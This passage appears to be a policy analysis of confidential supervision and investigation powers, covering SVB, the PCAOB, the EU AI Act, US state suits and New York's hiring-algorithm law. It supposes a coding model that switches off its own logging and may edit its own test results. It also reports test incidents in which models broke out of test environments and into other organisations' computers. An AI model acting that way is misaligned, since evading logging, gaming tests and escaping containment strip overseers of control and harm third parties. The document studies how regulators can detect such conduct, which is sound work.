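On 13 March the Federal Reserve (2023) announced a review and promised to publish it by 1 May. Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, described the main findings to the Senate on 28 March, about 16 months after supervisors issued the first of them. The Federal Reserve published the full review on 28 April, along with confidential letters supervisors had sent the bank. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks.

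The Federal Reserve concluded that the bank's managers had failed to manage its risks, and that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable it was or done enough to make it fix the problems they found. Supervisors had spent months drafting an agreement with the bank, which would also have been private, but had not finished it. In the review's view, KQED reported, looser rules adopted in 2019 and a less assertive culture had let the problems worsen.

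Secrecy did not hide everything, since the bank's own accounts for 2022 showed about $15 billion in unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, almost as much as its total equity. Few depositors reacted. Publishing the findings might also have caused the run earlier. But in late 2021 interest rates were still near zero and the losses on the bonds were small, so if the bank had lost deposits then, it could have sold bonds at a bearable price. Secrecy probably delayed the loss of confidence until late 2022 or after, when the bank could no longer do that.

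Confidentiality also protected the supervisors, because shareholders, depositors and most of Congress could not see that findings were piling up without an enforcement order. Even after the bank failed, the first official account came from the organisation at fault, and Barr had been in charge of supervision for the bank's last eight months. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, a post on bankregblog, called the conclusions about weakened supervision the review's most interesting and "most nebulous". Banking law does require an inspector general to report publicly when a bank failure causes a large loss to the deposit insurance fund. This outside check comes too late for the failed bank, but supervisors know that somebody will eventually read their files.

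### Private for twelve months

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. It uses conditional publication, a rule that keeps a finding private unless the audited party fails to correct it by a deadline. The process has six steps:

1. Inspectors examine a selection of a firm's audits and its quality control, meaning the way it trains, assigns and checks its staff. They visit firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and most others at least once every three years.
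2. The firm receives a draft report and has 30 days to challenge it before the board.
3. The board issues the final report, and the firm has up to 30 days to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board, to review any finding.
4. The board publishes Part I, which describes deficiencies in individual audits, including those in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion.
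5. Part II, on quality control, stays private at first. The firm has 12 months to show that it has dealt with the criticisms, according to PCAOB's *Remediation*.
6. If the board is not satisfied, it publishes the remaining criticisms, unless the firm appeals to the SEC and the SEC objects.

The rule gives firms a reason to correct a problem, because doing so keeps it out of the news. If the board published every finding immediately, a firm could still repair its reputation by announcing a fix, but it could not avoid the damage.

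But the process is slow. In a timeline that PCAOB staff prepared in 2026, inspectors examine audits of 2024 accounts between April and August 2025, and the report is dated March 2026. The firm then has until 31 March 2027 to respond, 27 months after the end of the financial year. The board must then review the response before it publishes anything. For Deloitte, one of the four largest audit firms, more than three years passed between the report in May 2008 and the release of its quality-control criticisms in October 2011.

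The board can also find a firm's response satisfactory, and keep the criticism private, while part of the problem remains. PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms*, from the time of the Deloitte release, explains that the board judges whether the firm made "sufficient effort and progress" in the 12 months.

### Did publication change anything?

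Research on what happens when the board releases Part II is mixed. Earlier work found that clients treated the release as new information about audit quality. Buslepp, DeLisle and Victoravich (2018) tested this by comparing changes in market share at firms whose criticisms became public with changes at other firms over the same period. They concluded that clients already seemed to know what was in Part II and whether the firm had corrected the problems. This is plausible because nothing stops an audit firm from telling its clients about its inspection. If so, the secrecy mainly keeps the findings from investors and the public.

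Publishing Part I seems to matter more to clients. Companies with small auditors have been more likely to change auditor after a public report of serious deficiencies, especially if they had independent and expert audit committees (the board members who oversee the accounts). Daniel Aobdia and Nemit Shroff studied auditors outside the United States, only some of which the PCAOB inspects. They found that inspected auditors gained 4–6% in market share after their reports became public. Audit Analytics' *The PCAOB’s Effect on Auditor Market Share*, which discusses their paper, adds that research overall suggests inspections have improved audit quality. But these results can't show how much of the improvement came from publication, since a firm that expects an inspection has a reason to work carefully even if the report is never published.

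The board's latest figures look like a success. Among the four largest firms, the share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency was 26% in the 2022 and 2023 inspections, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young, the share fell from 37% to 28% and then to 5%.

George Kramer, who worked in the board's legal office for 12 years, doubts that audits improved that much. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he estimates a 1 in 14,000 probability that chance explains the latest fall for the four firms. He also notes that the board dated all four reports the same day in 2025, while the 2026 reports are dated from 21 May to 22 July. He suspects that some firms persuaded the board, or possibly the SEC, to delete findings that inspectors had proposed.

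Kramer admits that this is speculation. The calculation rules out luck but not better audits or a different way of choosing which audits to inspect. The more important problem is that outsiders cannot find out, because the law makes draft reports, firms' objections and SEC reviews confidential. Even a board that had done nothing wrong might not be allowed to prove it. Kramer suggests that audit committees ask their auditors what changed between the draft and final reports, and that Congress ask the regulators.

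### The board in 2026

The board is under pressure. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. In January 2026 the SEC cut the board's budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million (SEC, 2026). A week later it named three new members and a new chairman, Jim Logothetis, who had spent 40 years at Ernst & Young. Only one member of the previous board stayed. Kramer notes that nobody has said publicly whether Logothetis took part in decisions about his old firm's report.

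In August the PCAOB was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*), and in November it reorganised its enforcement division (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*). Its inspections are to focus less on individual audits and more on firms' quality control. Vien, in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*, describes an amended quality-control standard, which the SEC approved on 2 November, as the foundation of that plan. Only criticisms of quality control start out private, so the change could move more of what inspectors find into the private part of the report.

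Conditional publication is still in use. On 1 September the PCAOB (2026) published further sections of two reports because the firm had not corrected its problems in time. Staff have proposed keeping the 12-month period and adding checkpoints within it, according to Starling Insights' *Modernizing US PCAOB Audit Inspections* (2026), but the board has not adopted the proposals.

### Twelve months at an AI developer

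Suppose a regulator applies the board's rule to Larkspur. On 1 March 2028 the regulator issues a report with two private criticisms: the coding model can switch off its own logging, and nobody outside the product team has the authority to stop a release. Larkspur has until 1 March 2029 to correct both.

A year is reasonable for the second problem, because Larkspur has to give someone that authority and the regulator needs to see whether managers respect it over several releases. A year is far too long for the first problem. If Larkspur replaces its coding model every four months, it will have done so three times by the deadline, and each replacement may have inherited the flaw. By the time the regulator publishes, Larkspur can say that it retired the faulty model long ago.

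That delay also weakens the threat. A company that cares only about money will correct a problem if

*C* < *p* × *R*

where *C* is the cost of the correction, *p* is the chance that the regulator publishes if the company does nothing, and *R* is the business the company would lose as a result. Say that the correction costs $10 million and publication would cost $50 million.

| Situation | *p* | *R* | Expected loss from doing nothing | Does Larkspur correct the flaw? |
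|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm regulator, model still in use | 50% | $50 million | $25 million | Yes |
| Lenient regulator, model still in use | 10% | $50 million | $5 million | No |
| Firm regulator, model already retired | 50% | $15 million | $7.5 million | No |

The numbers are invented, but they show that a long deadline can undo the rule as thoroughly as a lenient regulator can.

The correction period should therefore depend on the problem, just as Brundage and colleagues would check fast-changing systems more often than governance. For technical flaws, 90 days seems a sensible starting point. Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws in software, normally gives companies that long to fix a flaw before publishing the details. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws that METR and Redwood found in its monitoring system in roughly the same time.

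The correction period should end early if the developer releases a new model, unless the developer shows that the new model doesn't have the flaw. Retiring a model should not count as a correction. The regulator also needs the power to restrict a dangerous system immediately, because a private deadline doesn't protect people who are exposed to the system before the deadline passes.

Conditional publication also means that, even with a shorter deadline, other developers never hear about the logging flaw if Larkspur corrects it on time. The regulator could send them an anonymous warning, as NASA does with near-misses, but there are so few frontier developers that they might well guess the source.

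### Supervising the supervisor

Confidential supervision works only if the supervisor uses its powers, because nobody else knows there is a reason to act. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors could have escalated, but they delayed. A law could limit that discretion by requiring the supervisor to issue a public order when a serious finding stays open for a set time. It could also require an independent report after every serious AI incident, as banking law does after a costly bank failure.

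Conditional publication requires someone to judge honestly whether a company has corrected a problem, and companies have strong reasons to influence that judgement. Between 2015 and 2017, employees of the audit firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, some of them from former PCAOB staff whom KPMG had hired. AI regulators would recruit from the same small group of experts as developers, so they would need waiting periods before staff move between regulators and developers, and public records of which staff withdrew from which cases.

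Brundage and colleagues want their auditor of auditors to have several sources of funding, many board members from outside the AI and auditing industries, and more than one government with the power to appoint and remove them. The PCAOB's experience suggests that the last safeguard matters most. Listed companies and brokers pay for most of its work, so it does not depend on taxpayers' money, but the SEC approves its budget and chooses its members, and used both powers within eight days in January 2026.

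A supervisor can also publish figures about its own work without revealing anything about the companies. It could report how many findings are open, how old they are, and how many it dropped or softened after a company objected. An inspector general or a legislative committee could check those figures against a sample of the private files. If the Federal Reserve had published such figures every quarter without naming the banks, Congress could have asked in 2022 why one bank had so many unresolved findings and no enforcement order.

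## Opening an investigation without a complaint

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors examined the bank without waiting for a depositor to complain, and few depositors could have told them anything useful. AI regulators also can't count on outsiders to know about problems. In the Larkspur example, nobody outside the company knew about the nine unlogged hours, so an inspectorate that acted only on complaints would never have heard of them.

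An own-initiative investigation can go through seven steps:

1. Officials notice a sign of trouble, such as a news story, a tip from an employee or a company's own announcement.
2. They check whether they have the evidence that the law requires before they may act. Some laws require none, and others require a reason to suspect a breach.
3. They send preliminary questions, which the company may be free to ignore.
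4. They formally open an investigation, usually with a written decision.
5. They compel the company to produce documents, give access to its models or admit inspectors.
6. They close the case, accept promises from the company, order changes or seek a fine.
7. If the company objects, a court reviews what they did.

Lawmakers can restrict the power to investigate without a complaint at any step. If officials can open a case but can't compel documents, they learn only what the company volunteers. If they need strong evidence before they may ask anything, they will rarely start, because the company holds most of the evidence.

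### The EU's rules for AI systems

EU law distinguishes AI systems, such as chatbots and recruitment tools, from the general-purpose models many of them run on. The AI Office has different powers over each, even when one company makes both.

The powers over AI systems come largely from Regulation 2019/1020, a general law on product checks that also covers toys and machinery. Article 14(4) lists eleven powers that every market surveillance authority must have (EUR-Lex, 2024). Point (f) lets an authority start an investigation on its own initiative to identify breaches and end them, and sets no minimum level of suspicion. Other points let inspectors arrive unannounced, enter business premises, obtain products under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. An official could therefore subscribe to a chatbot as an ordinary customer and test it for weeks before the company knew. Member states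 may require the authority to get court approval before using a power.

National authorities supervise most AI systems. The AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems inside the very large platforms and search engines covered by the Digital Services Act, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. ChatGPT is therefore the AI Office's responsibility, but a German authority would normally supervise a recruitment tool that a German company builds on an OpenAI model.

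In 2026 EU lawmakers added Article 75a to the AI Act to set out what the AI Office may do about the systems it supervises. According to the copy of *Article 75a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the office may start an investigation when it has "reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach, and must then notify the company. The article doesn't define reasonable grounds, but the phrase presumably requires a specific fact, such as a researcher's test result, and not just a feeling that a company deserves a closer look.

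The AI Office needs reasonable grounds to formally open an investigation, but it may use its powers on its own initiative before then, which makes this threshold easier to meet. It can ask questions and use the answers as its grounds. On a plain reading, it could even carry out an inspection first.

The office can ask for information by simple request or by decision. A company may ignore a simple request, but it risks a fine if its reply is incorrect or misleading. When the office asks by decision, the company also risks a fine for an incomplete answer, and it can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union to review the decision. Either way, the office must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants and set a deadline.

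During an inspection, officials may enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms or files. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's approval, the judge checks that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive and may ask why the office suspects a breach. The judge may not question whether the inspection is necessary or demand the office's case file. Only the Court of Justice can rule on whether the office's decision was lawful.

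The biggest practical limit is geography, because most frontier developers have their main laboratories in the United States. An inspector in a Dublin office could ask to see records stored in California but could not visit the engineers who wrote them unannounced.

The office may also order a company to preserve data and may appoint outside experts and auditors. These auditors work for the regulator, so the company can't choose lenient ones or replace strict ones.

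The AI Office's known enforcement has so far concerned models, not systems, partly because the act's rules on high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). National authorities are also not ready. In April 2026, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed a contact point for only eight of the 27 member states, and three of those designations were still provisional. On the same page, the Commission calls individuals' complaints an "essential contribution" to enforcement, which suggests that it expects national authorities to rely heavily on them.

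### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

Articles 90 to 93 of the AI Act cover the models themselves. They give the AI Office a source of warnings that it lacks for systems, a scientific panel of independent experts. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the panel may send the office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the act's conditions for models with systemic risk, whose providers have extra duties. *Article 90* requires the panel to describe the facts and give its reasons, and lets it include information gathered on its own initiative. The Commission may then choose to use its powers, after informing a board of national representatives.

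The Commission can also act without an alert. Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, it may request any information necessary to assess whether a provider complies with the act, and the provider must supply it. The article requires no suspicion of a breach, so the Commission can routinely send every frontier developer the same questions. Mondaq puts the maximum fine for ignoring a request at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives 1%, but the act's article on fines supports the higher figure.

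Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model, after consulting the board, if the information it has received is insufficient or if it wants to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with the act, reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. Christoph explains that the Commission can also make a provider's promises about a systemic risk legally binding and declare that no further action is needed. Doing so may fix a problem quickly but may leave open whether the company broke the law.

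| Step | AI systems under the AI Office | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings from outside | Complaints from anyone; referrals from national authorities | Complaints from companies that build on the model; alerts from the scientific panel |
| Evidence needed to ask questions | None stated | None stated |
| Formal opening | Needs reasonable grounds to suspect a breach | Articles 90 to 93 contain no separate opening step |
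| Information requests | Optional or by decision | Provider must answer |
| Inspection of premises | Yes, in the EU | No; the office can demand access to the model |
| Strongest measure | Withdrawal or recall | Withdrawal or recall |

If Larkspur sold a chatbot in the EU, officials could search its European offices for evidence about the chatbot, but they would have to rely on written answers and remote tests for evidence about the model behind it. They might be tempted to use an inspection of the chatbot to look for evidence about the model. Article 75a restricts the information they collect to the purposes of the AI Act, but that would not prevent this because the act covers both the chatbot and the model. The company is better protected by the requirement that inspectors tell it the subject of the inspection, because a court could hold them to that subject.

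### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The European Commission's enforcement powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026. Before then, the AI Office held informal talks with developers about compliance. The Commission still describes such talks as its first choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

It used those powers within the month. On 26 August, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies had received requests, though Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August. Selected developers of the most advanced models received questions about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other set of requests went to companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks.

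By October the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. It asked how many incidents there had been, which ones had affected European companies, and how the developers had changed their risk assessments. It sent each company two requests and received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

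The companies may argue that the act doesn't cover models still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted part of this argument. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but the act would apply if a model got out of its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Larkspur's coding model never left the company, so on this reading the Commission might not be able to act on the nine hours. KultureGeek points to a possible answer in Article 55, which requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks from developing them.

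The Commission could act without a complaint, but it relied on the companies' own announcements. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and Anthropic followed at the end of the month. The Commission has not yet shown that it can discover an incident that a developer does not disclose. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), it has started building secure environments to test advanced models itself. These tests could reveal dangerous abilities that a company has missed or played down, but not what a model has already done inside the company.

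### What American officials may do unprompted

American agencies can often open investigations on less evidence than Article 75a requires. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate a company merely because it suspects a breach, or because it wants assurance that there isn't one. The agency's demands must fall within its legal authority, be reasonably specific and seek relevant information. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It used a power that does not require it to suspect a particular company of a breach.

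The Illinois act on frontier models gives officials much less power. Neither the state's emergency management agency nor the Attorney General has a right to see the evidence behind an audit. Under the state's older consumer fraud law, the Attorney General can demand sworn statements and documents when an investigation would serve the public interest, even if nobody has complained. But that law covers deceptive and unfair business practices, so to use it against Larkspur, the Attorney General would need to connect the logging failure to something like a misleading safety claim.

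The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would give federal officials more ways to act without a complaint. The Under Secretary for AI Security could use extra assessments to check that a very large developer had carried out recommended fixes, or to monitor a significant change in risk. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could also demand the verifier's supporting materials. The public could report safety incidents confidentially, but officials would not have to review the reports.

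The bill would give its strongest power to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, even if only the developer's staff used it. A provisional order could last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. The developer could ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days. Courts could not normally review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

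The July text contains no general power to subpoena a developer or inspect its premises. For a very large developer, the Under Secretary could use a licensed verifier, who would have access to its staff and systems. For a smaller one, officials would depend on the yearly audit, the company's own reports and tips from the public. The Secretary could therefore have the power to halt a smaller company's model but no good way to find out whether a halt is justified.

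### How California's case against OpenAI began

California's suit against OpenAI also began with an incident that the company had announced, the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, about three months after the announcement, and Bonta sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint states that OpenAI told the office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure counts incidents that OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI may have volunteered it, but the office had the power to demand answers. The figure is the best evidence so far of what this kind of investigation can add, since one notorious attack turned out to be among many reported incidents.

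Bonta sued OpenAI under general law, without needing a law specific to AI. The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the second is that OpenAI created a public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing. It also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

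The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But courts can count violations in ways that produce much larger sums. The state can also continue its investigation through the suit, because as a party it can now demand documents and testimony.

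Attorneys general have acted quickly when a harm was easy to see. In January 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of xAI about two weeks after sexualised images made with its Grok chatbot began to spread on X, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). In Florida, prosecutors opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI after reading ChatGPT's conversations with a gunman who killed two people at a university, according to the Florida Attorney General. These officials had images or chat logs to start from, but they would not see a faulty log inside a laboratory.

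### Japan and South Korea

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 lets the government study, without a complaint, cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and then give companies guidance and advice. The act expects companies to cooperate but sets no penalty if they refuse, so these studies depend on voluntary cooperation.

Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, the science minister may demand materials or send officials to investigate after a complaint, or without one if the minister suspects a breach of certain duties, including the safety duties for the largest models. Officials may enter the company's premises and examine its records, and the minister may order it to stop or correct a breach. But the maximum fine for disobeying is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large developer would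 probably obey anyway if it wanted to keep selling in South Korea.

### Why a hired auditor lacks this power

An auditor that a developer hires under the Illinois act can't open an investigation, because the act limits the auditor to checking whether one company complies with one section of the law. The House bill's yearly audit has the same limit. The developer would have to provide the materials, staff and systems "reasonably necessary" for that audit, so the developer could lawfully refuse a request about anything else.

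Suppose Larkspur's auditor reads a message in which an engineer wonders whether the coding model has been editing its own test results. If Larkspur made no promise about those results in its framework, the auditor has no clear right to the test files. If the engineer also suggests that a rival's model does the same, the auditor can't visit the rival.

The bill's licensed verifiers would have more freedom, because they would assess a developer continuously and could report whenever they thought it necessary. They could refer violations to the Attorney General, and they would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. A verifier could follow a new lead about catastrophic risk inside the company that hired it. But it could not choose which companies to examine, and if the company refused access, only government lawyers could take it to court.

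Lawmakers could give hired auditors some of this power by letting a regulator widen an audit at the auditor's request. The company would still pay, but it could no longer rely on a narrow scope to keep an awkward subject out of the audit.

### Complaints compared with random inspections

A simple calculation shows when complaints are likely to miss a problem. Suppose a faulty AI system affects 1,000 people, and each has a 0.01% chance of noticing the fault and complaining. If they act independently, the chance of at least one complaint is

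1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

Now suppose a regulator ignores complaints and inspects a random tenth of all firms each year. The chance that it visits this firm at least once in three years is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

The inspection figure stays the same however many people the fault affects, while the chance of a complaint depends heavily on their number.

| People affected | At least one complaint | At least one inspection in three years | Either |
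|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 27% | 27% |
| 100 | 1% | 27% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 27% | 34% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 27% | 73% |

Complaints become more useful than random inspections once about 3,200 people can see a fault. Random inspections are therefore most useful for finding faults that few people can see, including those in models that only a developer's staff use.

The figures leave out several things that matter:

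- An inspector may visit and find nothing. If each visit has an even chance of revealing the fault, the 27% falls to 14%. If the chance is one in three, it falls to about 10%, no better than complaints from 1,000 people.
- A complaint usually tells officials where to look, but they may ignore it or it may be wrong.
- People do not notice faults independently. One journalist can alert thousands of them, while a fault that looks like normal behaviour may escape everyone.
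- Firms that know an inspector might come have a reason to fix problems beforehand, and the calculation gives inspections no credit for this.
- Inspections cost far more than reading complaints.

The 0.01% figure is also invented, and it may be much too high for some AI systems. Someone an algorithm rejects for a job typically sees only the rejection.

There are so few frontier AI developers that a regulator could examine every one each year, as the PCAOB does with the largest audit firms, instead of choosing firms at random. It could then randomly select which models, teams and weeks of logs to check within each company.

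### Fishing, cost and the choice of targets

Companies object that officials who need no complaint will demand everything in the hope of finding something. This does happen, and a broad demand can occupy a company's lawyers and engineers for months. Limiting each demand works better than setting a stricter test for opening a case, which would give the most protection to the companies that reveal the least. Under Article 75a, the AI Office must state why it wants information and exactly what it wants. A request for two weeks of Larkspur's monitoring logs would easily meet this standard, while a request for every message its staff sent in two years should not. Regulation 2019/1020 also requires authorities to act proportionately, give exact grounds for any order and normally allow the company at least ten working days to respond before they issue it. In an emergency, the company is heard afterwards.

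The AI Office may recover all its supervision and enforcement costs, including staff and technical costs, from a company in connection with a breach. A company that has done nothing wrong doesn't pay the office's costs, but nobody compensates it for the time it spends on an inspection. The rule could give officials a small financial reason to find a breach, so the office's budget should not depend on the money it recovers.

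A more serious problem is that the office may have too few people to use its powers well. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. An understaffed regulator will tend to wait for scandals, because its staff then don't have to spend time finding out where to look.

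A body that chooses whom to investigate can choose unfairly, even when no politician interferes. In August the Commission sent its safety questions to some leading developers and not others. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said it had already held close talks with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. This explanation is reasonable, but outsiders can't check it because the Commission did not name the recipients. The Commission has also told companies that if they sign its voluntary code of practice, they will get more trust and fewer requests. A signature is a weak reason to look less closely, since OpenAI and Anthropic both signed and both later had models break into other organisations' systems.

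Published criteria for opening investigations would help. Regulation 2019/1020 already requires each member state to publish a summary of its enforcement strategy, which must normally cover its priorities. The AI Office could go further by sending all frontier developers the same basic questions every year and recording its reasons whenever it singles one out. A company that suspected unfair treatment could then ask a court to compare those reasons with how the office treated its rivals.

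## What public auditors and ombudsmen found when they examined algorithms

The European Commission has been able to enforce its rules on AI models for only four months, so it is too early to tell how well it chooses its targets. Public audit offices and ombudsmen have picked their own subjects and published the results for decades. Since 2017, some have examined algorithms that screen job applicants, award benefits or send out debt notices.

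### Where their powers come from

INTOSAI, the international association of public audit offices, has set out the basic principles for these offices in two declarations, published together as *Lima Declaration, Mexico Declaration*. Under the Lima Declaration of 1977, an audit office sets its own programme of work, reports to parliament every year and publishes that report. The eight principles of the 2007 *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* include full discretion in the office's work, unrestricted access to information, and the freedom to decide what its reports contain and when to publish them.

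Neither declaration is binding. An office's powers come from its country's constitution and statutes, although the UN General Assembly has encouraged governments to follow both texts. The principles also depend on each other. The IMF's *Independent Supreme Audit Institutions Promoting Fiscal Transparency* (2023) gives the example of an office with a broad mandate but too little money to carry it out. Publishing reports may likewise achieve little if nobody follows them up.

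An ombudsman's power to open cases comes from the statute that creates the post. Australia's Ombudsman Act 1976 lets the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigate federal departments after a complaint or on the Ombudsman's "own motion", and it requires no minimum level of suspicion in either case. The EU treaties also let the European Ombudsman act with or without a complaint.

Most audit offices and ombudsmen can't order anyone to change anything. They make recommendations and rely on parliament and the press to apply pressure.

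### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish summaries of bias audits, but the city has mostly waited for complaints before enforcing it. The law took effect in July 2023 and covers software that scores, ranks or filters people for jobs and promotions. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) allows an employer to use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. Employers must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

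The auditor's main job is to calculate impact ratios. For each category of sex and race, the auditor divides the share of applicants the tool selected by the share selected in the category with the highest rate. Under the four-fifths rule, a common rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool without violating this law.

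In a worked example in the city's rules, the auditor left out 250 people whom the tool had assessed but whose sex or race nobody had recorded. The first two rows below come from that example. The third shows what would happen if 50 of the 250 were Black applicants whom the tool rejected.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
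| Black, as recorded | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |
| Black, with 50 of the missing people added | 440 | 170 | 39% | 0.75 |

Missing data is a problem in the published audits. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every bias audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They found that many of the tools could breach the four-fifths rule after allowing for people whose sex or race was unknown. In one case, 22 such people would be enough to push the ratio below 0.8.

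Finding the audits took the team hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. Employers often erased an old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy. The team found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although nearly all of them use software to manage job applications.

An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), shows why it is hard to say how many employers break the law. The researchers had 155 students look for audits and notices from 391 employers, as a job seeker would. Eighteen employers had posted an audit report and 13 a notice. But the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have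 different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may not use such a tool. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. By the paper's calculation, a year of daily fines would cost at most $547,500, while a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost far more. A cautious lawyer might well advise a company to risk the fines rather than publish.

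### What the state's auditors found in New York

A regulator can get past null compliance by asking employers what software they use, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection did little of this. In January 2024 its spokesman said that the department enforced the law in response to complaints and had received none, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). In June 2025 the commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council that her agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She described an "education-first" approach and said the department had not received a significant number of complaints (Mayuga, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

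The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, is an elected official whose office can audit city agencies without an invitation. In December 2025, his auditors published a report on the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The department that enforces the law received two complaints in those two years, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for companies subject to the law.

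The auditors called the city's 311 hotline 12 times to test whether complaints about hiring tools would reach the department, and 75% of the calls did not, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In one call, the operator advised the caller to complain to the employer. The department had taken the low number of complaints as a sign that little was wrong, but had not checked whether the hotline worked.

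The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same 32 companies. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and where companies had posted the results. The city's technology office could have helped the department judge such questions, but the department rarely consulted it.

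The 17 potential violations are unproven and may involve fewer than 17 companies. However, the sample probably made the city's employers look good. Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had identified the 32 companies from their published audits, so neither review covered employers that had published none.

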